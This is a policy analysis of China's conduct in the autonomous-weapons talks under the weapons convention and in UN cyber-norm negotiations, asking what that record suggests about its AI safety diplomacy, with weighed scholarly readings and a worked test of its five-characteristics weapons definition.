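# China's record on autonomous weapons and cyber norms as a guide to its AI safety diplomacy

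## The two records and the question they are asked to answer

China's government says that artificial intelligence (AI) must always stay under human control. Other governments have few ways to check whether it will keep to this, so they look to its past promises about dangerous technology for guidance. The most similar promises concern lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and hacking by states. LAWS are weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention, though states still dispute the exact definition.

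China has endorsed limits in both fields. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen) reports that in 2018 China became the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to support a ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems. In 2015 it accepted United Nations norms for state conduct in cyberspace and agreed with the United States not to hack for commercial gain. Critics say that China's definition of the banned weapons covers almost nothing, because a weapon must have five characteristics at once to qualify, and that China's state hackers have kept hacking. Both criticisms could be true, but only the second is an accusation that China broke a commitment.

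This report assesses China's AI safety diplomacy, meaning its statements, proposals and agreements abroad about the risks of advanced AI and how to govern them. The main text is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. It stresses human oversight in military uses, as Gerald Mako notes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). China also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit in November 2023, and a year later Xi and the US president, Joe Biden, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

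### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

States negotiate about LAWS mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which was adopted in 1980 and entered into force in 1983. The convention itself contains general provisions, while the prohibitions are in five protocols on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose a further protocol on a weapon that the existing ones do not cover, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Supporters of a LAWS treaty want such a protocol. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent because it banned a weapon before anyone had used it.

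Informal talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (the LAWS expert group), open to all CCW parties, has continued them. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This wording left open whether the instrument would be binding.

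Consensus means that a decision passes only if no party formally objects. The written rules do not require it. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refers decisions to Article 8 of the convention. Rosert (2021) explains in *Majorities, Not Consensus* how the custom grew from that article. Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which delegates had adopted without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. The UN's legal office advised in 1995 that the parties were free to choose another procedure, but they kept the custom. In the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) from a later review conference, the president affirmed that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had taken no decision by vote.

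Every party therefore holds a veto in practice. When some states would not accept bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, supporters of the bans negotiated separate treaties outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2008. The veto also shaped the outcome on LAWS in November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers stopped the 128 parties from opening negotiations on a binding treaty. The parties instead gave the LAWS expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and adds Israel to the list of opponents. Neither article names China as an opponent.

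That absence supports only limited conclusions. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two UN disarmament officials, observe in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that consensus lets states "hide behind" the one delegation that objects, so opposition looks more isolated than it is. A government that privately dislikes a ban can endorse it in speeches as long as it expects another state to block it, and there will be no voting record to distinguish it from a government that sincerely wants the ban. Evidence of what China wants therefore has to come from the texts it proposes, the conditions it attaches and the weapons it builds.

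### How the UN makes norms for cyberspace

The UN has produced norms rather than a treaty on hacking by states. UN cyber expert groups did much of the drafting. They share the title "Group of Governmental Experts" with the LAWS body but are separate from it and much smaller, with 15 states in 2013 and 20 in 2015. Such groups formally advise the UN Secretary-General, but Ebo and Prizeman describe how they have become places where governments negotiate. They have no formal rules of procedure, but by custom every member must agree to any substantive recommendation, and a single expert has sometimes blocked a report.

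The 2015 group, which included China, Russia and the United States, reached agreement. Maurer (2016) quotes the main results in *The New Norms*. A state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure. It should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain of digital products, and it must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts. Such norms then go to the General Assembly, which can vote on them, but its resolutions are generally only recommendations. From 2021 to 2025 a working group open to all UN members continued the work and adopted three progress reports and a final report, all by consensus.

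A state can let a text pass without agreeing with all of it. After the working group's 2023 report, China and ten other states, including Russia and Iran, complained in a joint statement about its language on human rights, humanitarian law and gender, and said that they "reserve the right to interpret or reject" whatever contradicted their national principles, policies and laws. In 2025 the United States similarly dissociated itself from four named paragraphs of the final report because they mentioned gender or the UN's development goals. The joint statement that China backed was open-ended, so it is harder to say which parts of the 2023 report China accepted without qualification.

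### Binding duties and voluntary norms

A legally binding instrument, such as a treaty or a CCW protocol, creates legal duties for the states that join it. A state that lets a treaty text pass in negotiations may later enter a reservation or never join. States also join the CCW's protocols separately. In July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, but the blinding-laser protocol had 109 and the one on explosive remnants had 97. If a state violates an instrument it has joined, it acts unlawfully, and the injured states can demand that it stop and repair the harm.

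A voluntary norm is a standard of conduct that states endorse politically without accepting a new legal duty. France and Germany proposed a declaration of this kind on LAWS in 2018, as a compromise between supporters and opponents of a treaty. A state that violates a voluntary norm may damage its reputation, or face sanctions if another government objects strongly enough, but the norm alone gives nobody a legal claim.

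Voluntary norms and binding law overlap in practice. The 2015 norm on critical infrastructure applies only to activity that international law already forbids, so anyone who alleges a violation must first show what the law forbids, and states disagree about that. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already governs how an army may use an autonomous weapon, with or without a LAWS treaty. Even when rules are binding, outsiders can't always check compliance. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states are supposed to review the legality of new weapons themselves, and Mako writes in an article for the Lieber Institute that China, like the other major powers, reveals very little about its reviews.

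China's AI pledges so far are political commitments, like the cyber norms, but their subject is closer to that of the weapons talks, where human control is also the central phrase.

### Four questions and four kinds of gap

Arguments about China's reliability often jump from a speech to a weapon, or from a norm to a hacked network, and leave out the steps between. Four questions put the steps back:

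1. What exactly did the state promise?
2. Whom does the promise bind, and from when?
3. What did the state then do, and how do outsiders know?
4. Does the act fall inside the promise?

The exact words matter because arms control texts often prohibit less than their titles suggest. The CCW's blinding-laser protocol prohibits using or transferring such lasers, so a state can design and stockpile them without violating it. Dates and membership also matter, because a government cannot violate a treaty that it has not joined or that is not yet in force.

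The question about conduct is usually the hardest of the four to answer in these two fields. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike can look exactly like one that does not, because they differ in their software and their crews' orders. Hackers route their work through other people's computers, so attribution, the judgement that a particular state or group was behind an intrusion, rests on evidence of very uneven quality. A government's own admission or procurement notice is strong evidence. Code that independent researchers can examine is useful, though it may show who wrote a tool without showing who ordered its use. An accusation from a rival government that keeps its evidence secret deserves less weight, but it should count for more if others with separate evidence reach the same conclusion.

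With answers in hand, four kinds of gap between word and deed come apart. Imagine a coastal state beside a strait that ferries cross.

In an example of a broken promise, the state joins a treaty against laying mines in the strait. A year after the treaty enters into force, its navy lays thirty mines there, and the defence minister defends the decision on television. The treaty's wording is clear, the duty had begun, and nobody disputes the facts. If the state had only endorsed a voluntary norm against mining, it would still have broken its promise, but the norm itself would give the ferry companies' governments no legal claim.

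A state can keep a promise that is too narrow to cover its conduct. For example, it might pledge never to lay mines that explode on contact with a hull, then fill a strait with mines that a ship's magnetic field sets off. It has kept its pledge, but the ferries crossing the strait are no safer. This may well be bad faith, but anyone who read the pledge closely could have seen the gap on the day the state made it.

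A state can postpone a promise by attaching a condition to it. Suppose a state says it will accept a ban on naval mines once all its neighbours agree on what counts as a mine. Ten years later they have not agreed, and its navy is still laying mines. The state has not broken its promise, because the condition has not been met. Its sincerity can be judged by whether it spent those years offering definitions and making concessions, or objecting to every draft, including drafts close to its own.

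Sometimes the state denies the conduct or others dispute it. Suppose a mine with no markings sinks a ferry. A neighbour announces that the fragments match the state's arsenal but will not publish the laboratory report, and the state blames smugglers. The state's promise may be clear, but it is uncertain who laid the mine. Or everyone might agree who laid the device but disagree about whether it was a mine. In both cases, an honest observer can only say how likely a violation is.

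A single case can show several of these gaps. A promise can be both narrow and conditional, and a state can deny an act that its promise would not have covered anyway. Telling the gaps apart matters for AI because they have different remedies. If promises fail because they are narrow or conditional, negotiators can ask for better wording and a fixed date, and may win a useful commitment. Better wording will not help much with a state that breaks clear promises, so its partners need ways to detect and penalize violations.

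### Who speaks and who acts for China

"China" in these sentences refers to at least three organisations. The Foreign Ministry negotiates, explains China's positions at the CCW and the UN cyber talks, and answers foreign accusations of hacking, but it does not command soldiers or hackers.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The PLA buys and tests weapons with autonomous functions and would be the one to use them. It also has cyber units. The Ministry of State Security is the main civilian intelligence agency, responsible for espionage abroad and counter-espionage at home. Western governments attribute many cyber intrusions to it or to private contractors working for it.

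A promise that diplomats make in Geneva or New York changes nothing until the leadership gets one of the other two to act on it. In early 2016, a few months after the new agreement with Washington, Maurer doubted that this would go smoothly. He wrote that carrying out the agreement would test Xi's control over the PLA, since some military hackers probably made money on the side from stolen data and rogue operations might continue after an order to stop. This was a forecast, and Maurer offered no direct evidence of such disobedience. Disobedience would not excuse a breach under international law, which treats the conduct of any state organ as the state's own. The reason for a breach still matters to anyone trying to predict how China will carry out an AI pledge, because a leadership that cannot make its agencies comply might accept help with monitoring them, whereas one that never meant to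 comply would have every reason to refuse.

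## Four readings of China's record

Specialists largely agree that China's words on autonomous weapons and hacking are in tension with its conduct, but they disagree about why. Sceptics think the mismatch is deliberate. Others think the government keeps to the letter of its promises while using every loophole, or that its diplomats and soldiers pursue different aims. The Chinese government denies any mismatch. The same person may argue for more than one of these readings, as Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, did in articles published eight days apart in April 2018.

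### The sceptical reading

Sceptics argue that China endorses norms because doing so improves its image and puts pressure on its rivals, while the wording does not restrict its own programmes. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) noted that China's delegation called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons on the same day that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. Kania concluded that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons.

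Kania's explanation draws on the PLA doctrine of legal warfare, which means using law to gain the upper hand over an adversary instead of accepting it as a limit on oneself. A call for a ban fits that doctrine because it puts more pressure on the US military, which is more exposed than the PLA to public opposition to "killer robots". China's definition also helps, because states that ban only weapons with five extreme characteristics implicitly approve the rest, such as a highly autonomous weapon with an off switch.

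A ban that covers almost nothing would not restrain the American military either, so any pressure on Washington would have to come from people who hear that China supports a ban but never read its definition. That could well happen, but Kania raised the idea only as a possibility worth considering, and cited no Chinese document that sets out such a plan for the weapons talks. Kania also thought the PLA unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons in battle, because its commanders prize centralized control and hesitate to give even their own subordinates much freedom. If so, China could comply with a ban on such weapons without giving anything up, for reasons unrelated to the law.

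Gerald Mako was more confident eight years later. In the March 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Mako describes China's position as low-risk for Beijing because it is protected both by the five-characteristics test and by China's insistence on negotiating a treaty only "when the conditions are mature", which means after states have agreed on definitions and scope. Mako adds that China's narrow criteria help keep states divided over definitions. On this view, China is helping to cause the disagreement that it gives as its reason for waiting. China abstained in November 2025 when 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution calling for urgent work towards a binding instrument. Mako expects small concessions on terminology but no real change, because that would require outside pressure that nobody is applying.

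Mako's second article, the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), extends the argument from diplomats to weapons makers. A few huge state-owned companies build most of the PLA's equipment, and Communist Party committees inside them shape their priorities. Such a system could in theory impose the same legal standards on every project. Mako found little public evidence that Chinese designers build in safeguards such as abort functions or auditable records, and concluded that speed usually takes priority. Sceptics can argue from this centralization that the gap between China's words and deeds is a choice. But a secretive industry would leave little public evidence of legal reviews even if it carried them out, and Mako concedes that Western arms makers are not uniformly transparent or compliant.

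The sceptics also disagree among themselves about what kind of bad faith they see. Mako and Kania mostly describe promises so narrow that China can keep them without giving anything up. Other sceptics, whose work deals directly with AI, say China breaks its promises outright.

### The conditional reading

Kania's other article, The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018), examined Chinese hacking after the 2015 agreement with the United States and was less damning. Intrusions had declined, and Kania found fairly limited evidence of any that blatantly violated the agreement's terms. Those that continued tended to fall within loopholes in its wording. Each government had promised not to "knowingly" support the theft of intellectual property, which may have encouraged Chinese agencies to work through contractors with deniable links to the state. The agreement also covered only theft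 meant to give companies a competitive advantage, so a hacker who stole from a defence manufacturer, or took technology with both civilian and military uses, could claim a strategic purpose.

Holders of the conditional reading conclude from this pattern that precise wording can restrain China, but only from conduct the wording covers. China seems to have adapted to the agreement's wording, which it would have had no reason to do if it attached no weight to the agreement.

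A drop in visible violations could reflect restraint, better concealment or some of each, because careful hackers leave less for outsiders to find. Kania reported that groups linked to the Ministry of State Security had become stealthier, and repeated a warning by US trade investigators that public information covers only a fraction of the activity. US prosecutors had also charged people connected to one contractor over intrusions at plainly commercial victims, and Kania called China's adherence to even the technical terms "incomplete and imperfect at best".

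On this reading, the consequences of a breach matter as much as the wording of a commitment. Kania doubted that diplomacy alone would end technology theft while Chinese industry depended on foreign inventions, because the party's leaders treat economic strength as part of national security. Their conduct would change when their incentives did, for instance if China's own research made stolen designs less valuable.

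The wider history of Chinese arms control gives this reading some support. In the article on strategic ambiguity, Kania cites the political scientist Iain Johnston, whose research showed that China after Mao sometimes joined arms control treaties that constrained its own forces. A state that cared only about its image would have little reason to do that. But Johnston's finding covers only some treaties, so anyone who holds the conditional reading still has to explain which promises China keeps. One hypothesis is that it keeps those that are specific and costly to break. Negotiators who accept this hypothesis would keep words like "knowingly" out of any AI agreement, avoid tests of motive, and settle in advance what happens to a party that cheats.

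### The divided-state reading

Both of these explanations treat China as a single actor that chooses its words and then its conduct. Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, look instead at the different groups whose work shapes China's position. They find that people working in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy follow competing practices and develop different ideas of how much control a human should have over a machine. These differences pull China's position on LAWS in different directions, so it looks ambivalent from outside even if nobody intended it to.

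This reading rests on the theory that norms grow out of repeated practice as well as government declarations. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the theory with air defence systems. Over decades, engineers automated more of the targeting process, often leaving human operators only a brief chance to veto an attack. Reduced human control became normal without any government announcing it as a standard. The same could happen in China while its diplomats call for a ban. The paper suggests that investment and technological momentum may make autonomous weapons impossible to stop there, "despite an intention to ban" them.

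Jinghan Zeng, a professor at Lancaster University, described the divisions in more detail to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee. In the transcript, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), Zeng says China is "not a unitary actor" and has no coherent definition of an autonomous weapon. Diplomats want China to lead in writing the norms, while military interests want less regulation. Within the PLA, some thinkers put human control first, and others believe China can gain an advantage over the United States only by removing humans as far as possible. Zeng did not know which side had more influence.

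Zeng also pointed to an obstacle facing any advocate of removing humans. The PLA has long chosen soldiers who are both "red" (loyal to the party) and expert, and it gives them years of political education. It has no obvious way to do the same for a machine, so a weapon that acts on its own is a political problem for the party as well as a legal one. Kania tells of a Chinese chatbot that went offline after it answered "No" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

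The weakness of this reading is that Xi has authority over both the PLA and the Foreign Ministry. If diplomats and soldiers diverge for years, he has either failed to notice, failed to stop it or decided to let it continue, and sceptics will choose the last explanation. They can add that China's five-characteristics test stayed the same through the 2025 sessions of the LAWS expert group, as Mako reports, which looks more like settled policy than a continuing struggle.

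Real disagreement and deliberate ambiguity can exist together. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), a survey of official, military and academic writing in China, found that Chinese authors actively debate the ethics of military AI and that the state uses ambiguity to balance international cooperation against national security. It also identified the primacy of party-led human control as a defining principle. Beijing may therefore be sincere when it promises to keep AI under human control, but mean the party's command over its forces rather than a soldier's judgement about each strike.

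### Beijing's own account

Chinese officials see their country as a responsible power that has kept its word. In a working paper for the weapons convention, China (2025) says it has faithfully fulfilled its obligations, filed its reports on time, paid its dues in full and donated each year to the unit that supports the convention. China belongs to all five of the convention's protocols and has helped more than 40 countries with demining since 1998. It describes its approach to military AI as consistently "responsible and constructive". It wants rules that balance legitimate military security needs with humanitarian concerns, agreed by consensus in a forum open to all states.

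In these terms, the conduct that critics attack makes sense. China never promised to give up military AI, so building it breaks no promise. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that at a 2026 summit on military AI, China said it would keep making its forces more "intelligentized" while avoiding an arms race and keeping its policy transparent. Both China and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. Chinese diplomats also reject the charge that their definition of LAWS is too narrow, and according to Zeng, they consider it necessary.

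Much of the support for this account comes from China's fear of the United States. Bode and colleagues observe that Chinese statements emphasize the danger that technologically advanced states will use autonomous weapons to start wars or pursue hegemony. Many Chinese analysts watched American drone campaigns after 2001 and concluded that the United States was ahead. A government that expects to face such weapons has a real interest in banning them. This counts against the sceptics' view, although the same fear also gives China a motive to prefer a ban that restricts the United States more than China.

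Chinese officials present their country as a victim of hacking. They have repeatedly denounced American "cyber hegemonism", a phrase Kania records, and they have some grounds for complaint. Kania acknowledges in The Strategist that the United States has hacked foreign companies, including the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei. American intent may have differed from that of China's commercial spies, but outsiders can rarely establish what a government does with stolen data. Being a victim does not show that China is innocent, since a state can be both a target and a source of intrusions.

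Independent scholars in China make a more moderate version of the case. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, compares China's position papers with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and finds them not fundamentally at odds "in spirit". Qi, who teaches at Peking University, is more candid than the official texts, accepting that both countries want new military advantages and not just to defend the status quo. But principles that agree in spirit may still be applied differently. The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before deployment, and Qi names no equivalent Chinese procedure.

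The official account is hardest to test on autonomous weapons, where it matters most, because the convention has no protocol on them for China to obey or violate. China's punctual reports and payments are evidence that it takes the convention's existing duties seriously, but they provide little evidence about autonomous weapons.

### What the readings predict about AI safety

Most holders of these readings were writing about weapons or hacking, but their arguments lead to different expectations about AI.

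| Reading | What China will do about AI safety | What would count against the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical: China makes empty promises | Endorse safety and human control in terms that rule out nothing it plans to do, and keep those promises | China accepts a limit that stops a programme it already has |
| Sceptical: China breaks promises | Sign limits in return for technology, violate them and ask for more | China keeps a costly limit for years without a new concession |
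| Conditional | Keep precise commitments when a breach would be expensive, and move its activity to whatever the wording leaves out | China violates a precise commitment despite a likely penalty, or honours a vague one at real cost |
| Divided state | Carry out pledges unevenly, with civilian regulators ahead of the PLA and the intelligence services | All the agencies change course together soon after a pledge |
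| Beijing's own | Honour what it signs, prefer UN forums and resist rules that would hold back its development | Strong independent evidence that China broke an AI commitment |

The question became practical in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The dialogue was set to end a two-year freeze on direct talks about AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. American analysts were already arguing over what China's record implied for such talks.

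In *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies make one of the bleakest forecasts. They predict that Beijing will trade apparent cooperation on AI safety for access to American technology, help write agreements that weaken American companies, then breach those agreements and demand new concessions. Their evidence comes mainly from other fields, including the theft of reactor designs from the American company Westinghouse, sanctions on North Korea, climate pledges and COVID-19. Some of it is disputed, such as their claim that the virus probably came from a laboratory. They discuss neither the weapons talks nor the 2015 promise on hacking, so their forecast depends on treating very different kinds of commitment as one record.

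Chris McGuire applies the arms control record most directly in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China on Biden's National Security Council, argues that Beijing would see any limit on its AI as arms control. PLA strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and some blame Soviet concessions for the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders also have not had an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which pushed Washington and Moscow into their first agreements. McGuire therefore thinks China is extremely unlikely to accept meaningful constraints on its ability to catch up in AI, and unlikely to obey them if it did.

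McGuire calls China's compliance with past arms control commitments "poor" but gives no example of a broken one, so the claim is less convincing than the account of PLA thinking. The proposed remedy also belongs to the conditional reading. McGuire argues that if tighter export controls widened the American lead, China would be far more likely to comply because it would fear detection and reprisal. But McGuire also says that any agreement today would be "impossible to verify". Both claims can be true only if superior American AI would make cheating much easier to detect, which McGuire assumes without showing how.

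Other analysts reach more hopeful conclusions from much the same facts. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* accepts that critics may be right that Beijing has a long history of "dissembling" on arms control, but cites the 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons as proof that narrow agreements are possible, and suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA as a next step. This is close to the conditional reading, although the nuclear statement shows only that China will make a narrow commitment, and nobody outside China can readily confirm that China is keeping it.

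MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, draw a different lesson from the nuclear statement. Each country had its own reasons to keep humans in charge and did not make its restraint depend on the other's. The two negotiated only when and how to announce it. MacCarthy and Schonander want AI talks to work the same way, with experts exchanging methods of testing and risk reduction and neither side making concessions. This approach avoids McGuire's objection because China would make no promise that it might break, but it would also leave both governments free to do as they liked whenever their interests changed.

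The United States sent technical experts to the only earlier round of official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent mostly diplomats, who complained about export controls. McGuire concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to obtain technology. MacCarthy and Schonander call the delegations mismatched and advise both sides to pair senior officials with specialists next time. On the divided-state reading, the Foreign Ministry may simply have run the meeting and brought the people and grievances it had. The choice of delegates alone cannot show which explanation is right. If China sends engineers with authority to discuss their work and the talks still return to export controls, McGuire's explanation will look stronger.

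Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends that cooperation start with the misuse of AI by non-state actors, and McGuire agrees that both countries have an interest in keeping dangerous models away from such actors. Cooperation on this would be only weak evidence for one reading over another, because all four allow for China to act in its own interest.

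### The five points in dispute

The readings part on five points, some of them about facts and some about what follows from the facts.

1. **Is the weapons definition empty?** Zeng knew of no existing weapon that met China's test, and sceptics conclude that the ban would prohibit nothing. Chinese diplomats reply that they are writing rules for weapons to come. The text itself leaves room for argument. In a working paper, China (2022) wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five. This could mean that other kinds of weapon might join the list. It could also mean that a weapon must have still more characteristics before the ban applies, which would make the definition even narrower.

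2. **Do China's military programmes contradict its position?** Sceptics often make this charge together with the charge of emptiness, but the two pull against each other. The less the definition covers, the harder it is for any Chinese weapon to violate it. A weapon might still contradict China's broader statements that humans must always keep control. Whether any does depends on how the PLA uses it, and on whether a supervisor who can only interrupt an attack counts as being in control.

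3. **Did the 2015 promise change China's behaviour?** The conditional reading depends on a yes. Sceptics can attribute the fall in visible hacking to better concealment, and anyone who stresses divisions within the state can point out that the PLA was reorganizing its cyber forces at about the same time. To separate these explanations, one needs to know when the decline began and which agencies it affected.

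4. **Do the UN norms forbid the later intrusions?** Critics say that China has ignored norms it helped to write. Song and Pehamberger (2026) count eleven of them and note that UN members adopted them unanimously. China has questioned the legitimacy of the small expert groups that drafted them, but an objection to the drafting body is not a rejection of the norms. The harder problem is whether the norm on critical infrastructure reaches hidden access that has not yet damaged anything.

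5. **Is the record peculiar to China, and does it carry over to AI?** Bode and colleagues find that the United States has tried to shape the weapons debate without binding its own programmes, which is close to what sceptics say of China. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* reaches a sceptical conclusion about AI treaties from Japanese and Soviet conduct, without relying on China's record at all. If great powers in general behave this way, the evidence supports caution about any rival and says less about Beijing in particular. As for AI, Beijing itself has encouraged the comparison. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* observes that China's 2025 white paper on arms control, unlike those of 1995 and 2005, has a chapter that takes in both cyberspace and AI. But the comparison is only as good as the match between the commitments. A treaty limiting AI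 development would resemble the arms control that PLA strategists distrust, whereas an exchange of testing methods would ask China to give up very little.

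## What China has proposed and accepted on autonomous weapons

China has set out its position on lethal autonomous weapons in a few short papers and statements. Since 2016 it has supported some kind of binding rule, but it has changed its position on how much the rule should cover and how soon states should negotiate it.

### The papers from 2016 to 2025

China initially took a broad view of the dangers of LAWS. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), which it gave to a CCW review conference that December, China doubted that LAWS could tell soldiers from civilians. It said they could not make proportionate decisions, which weigh the military value of an attack against the expected harm to civilians, and warned that they would make wars cheaper and more frequent. China also thought national legal reviews of new weapons could not solve these problems, because the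 reviews vary from state to state and bind nobody. It therefore supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the one on blinding lasers.

In the same paper, China called agreement on the definition and scope of LAWS the "precondition and basis" for discussing anything else, a condition it has kept ever since. China also wanted a strict definition of the human role, and it dismissed "human judgement" and "meaningful human control", phrases widely used by campaigners and other governments, as vague. Asking to define LAWS first was fair at the time, because states had no agreed definition and, as China noted, most of them denied that such weapons existed.

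On 13 April 2018, the last day of a meeting of the LAWS expert group, China announced for the first time that it wanted to negotiate and conclude a protocol prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) says that when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked what the ban would cover, the delegation replied that China supported a ban on use, but not on development or production. The campaign listed China among 26 states calling for a ban, with an asterisk beside its name.

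Under a ban only on use, as with blinding lasers, an army could still build and stockpile the weapon, so other states would have nothing to inspect before the first attack. China's 2016 paper had also supported a protocol only on use, so China had not weakened an earlier offer. Its working paper for the April 2018 meeting introduced the five characteristics.

In December 2021 China gave the next review conference a position paper on military AI as a whole. The *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), from the following August, is the fullest account of its position on autonomous weapons. In it, China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has all five characteristics. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control, complies with humanitarian law, and can be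 suspended by a human at any time. China argued that a weapon can automate some of the steps between observing a target and attacking it without becoming indiscriminate, so a general ban could weaken legitimate defences.

This was more relaxed than China's position in 2016, when it treated indiscriminate and disproportionate killing as problems with LAWS in general and national reviews as an inadequate remedy. In 2022 it accepted that highly autonomous weapons could comply with the law, and it wanted countries to "decide on their own specific measures" to regulate them. The change may be smaller than it looks, because China had not defined LAWS in 2016 and may have had only extreme weapons in mind. Either way, the ban is the only binding international rule in the 2022 proposal. Beyond it, China suggested exchanges of experience and perhaps some ethical norms.

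By October 2025, China's timing for negotiations had become vague as well. *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the formula that Mako criticizes, negotiating only "when the conditions are mature". "Mature" could mean anything, but China first wants agreement on working characterisations and on scope, and it is fairly easy to check whether those have been agreed. These two conditions closely resemble China's 2016 precondition, so its eagerness in April 2018 looks like the exception.

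### Three weapons and the five conditions

A weapon must meet every one of China's conditions before the ban applies. In the 2022 wording, they are:

1. Lethality: the weapon has a sufficient lethal payload and means of delivering it.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, "there is no way to terminate the operation".
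4. Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: the weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

The first of three hypothetical weapons is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target and dives into it. This one picks its own target, but an operator can call off the dive by radio. The second is a swarm of small drones that attacks only armoured vehicles and that nobody can supervise or recall after launch. The third is an armed ground robot that has an off switch and improves its tactics in the field in ways its makers did not foresee.

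| Condition | Loitering munition with an abort link | Swarm that attacks only armoured vehicles | Learning robot with an off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Met | Met | Met |
| Autonomy | Not met while the operator can intervene | Met | Met if nobody supervises it |
| Impossibility of termination | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Indiscriminate killing | Depends on how it picks targets | Not met | Depends on how it picks targets |
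| Evolution | Not met | Not met | Met |

China's ban would cover none of them. The loitering munition would be exempt because it has an abort link, even if the operator never uses it. If an enemy jammed the link in flight, nobody could stop the attack. China has not explained whether the third condition applies to a weapon's design or to its state when it strikes. If only the design counts, a munition whose link fails in every battle would still fall outside the ban.

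The swarm is the hardest case for defenders of the test because it comes close to what most people mean by a killer robot. Software decides which vehicles to destroy, and no human can intervene. The ban does not cover it because it can tell an armoured vehicle from a bus. But a swarm that recognizes tanks perfectly might still attack one whose crew was trying to surrender, or one parked beside a full hospital.

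A working switch exempts the learning robot, even though the robot might alarm its own makers. An engineer could easily keep any weapon outside the ban, because a weapon is exempt if it fails to meet just one condition. The ban therefore gives designers little incentive to make weapons safer. The swarm's makers, for example, would not need to add a recall signal, because the swarm's choice of targets already exempts it.

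These cases also show that a weapon can fit neither of China's two categories. Humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, but they cannot suspend the swarm, or the loitering munition once its link is down. Neither weapon has all five characteristics of an unacceptable one. China's paper has no third category, so it is unclear whether China would prohibit such weapons, regulate them or do neither.

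The requirement that humans can suspend a weapon at any time would, if it bound every state, restrict armies far more than the ban would, and it would rule out the swarm. Critics who quote only the five conditions tend to miss this. But China would let each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, so no outsider could insist on the requirement.

The condition on autonomy is also unclear about what counts as human intervention. If a commander's order to launch counts, no weapon could meet the condition. China presumably means intervention after launch, since elsewhere in the paper it describes autonomous weapons as carrying out missions that humans have assigned. China also invited "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution, so it seems to regard the wording as unfinished.

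### Whether the ban is empty

Sceptics argue that the ban would change nothing. Humanitarian law already forbids the use of indiscriminate weapons. China's fourth condition covers only indiscriminate weapons, so using any weapon in the banned class is already unlawful, and the other four conditions can only make the class smaller. An army also would not want a weapon that it could not stop and that might attack its own troops.

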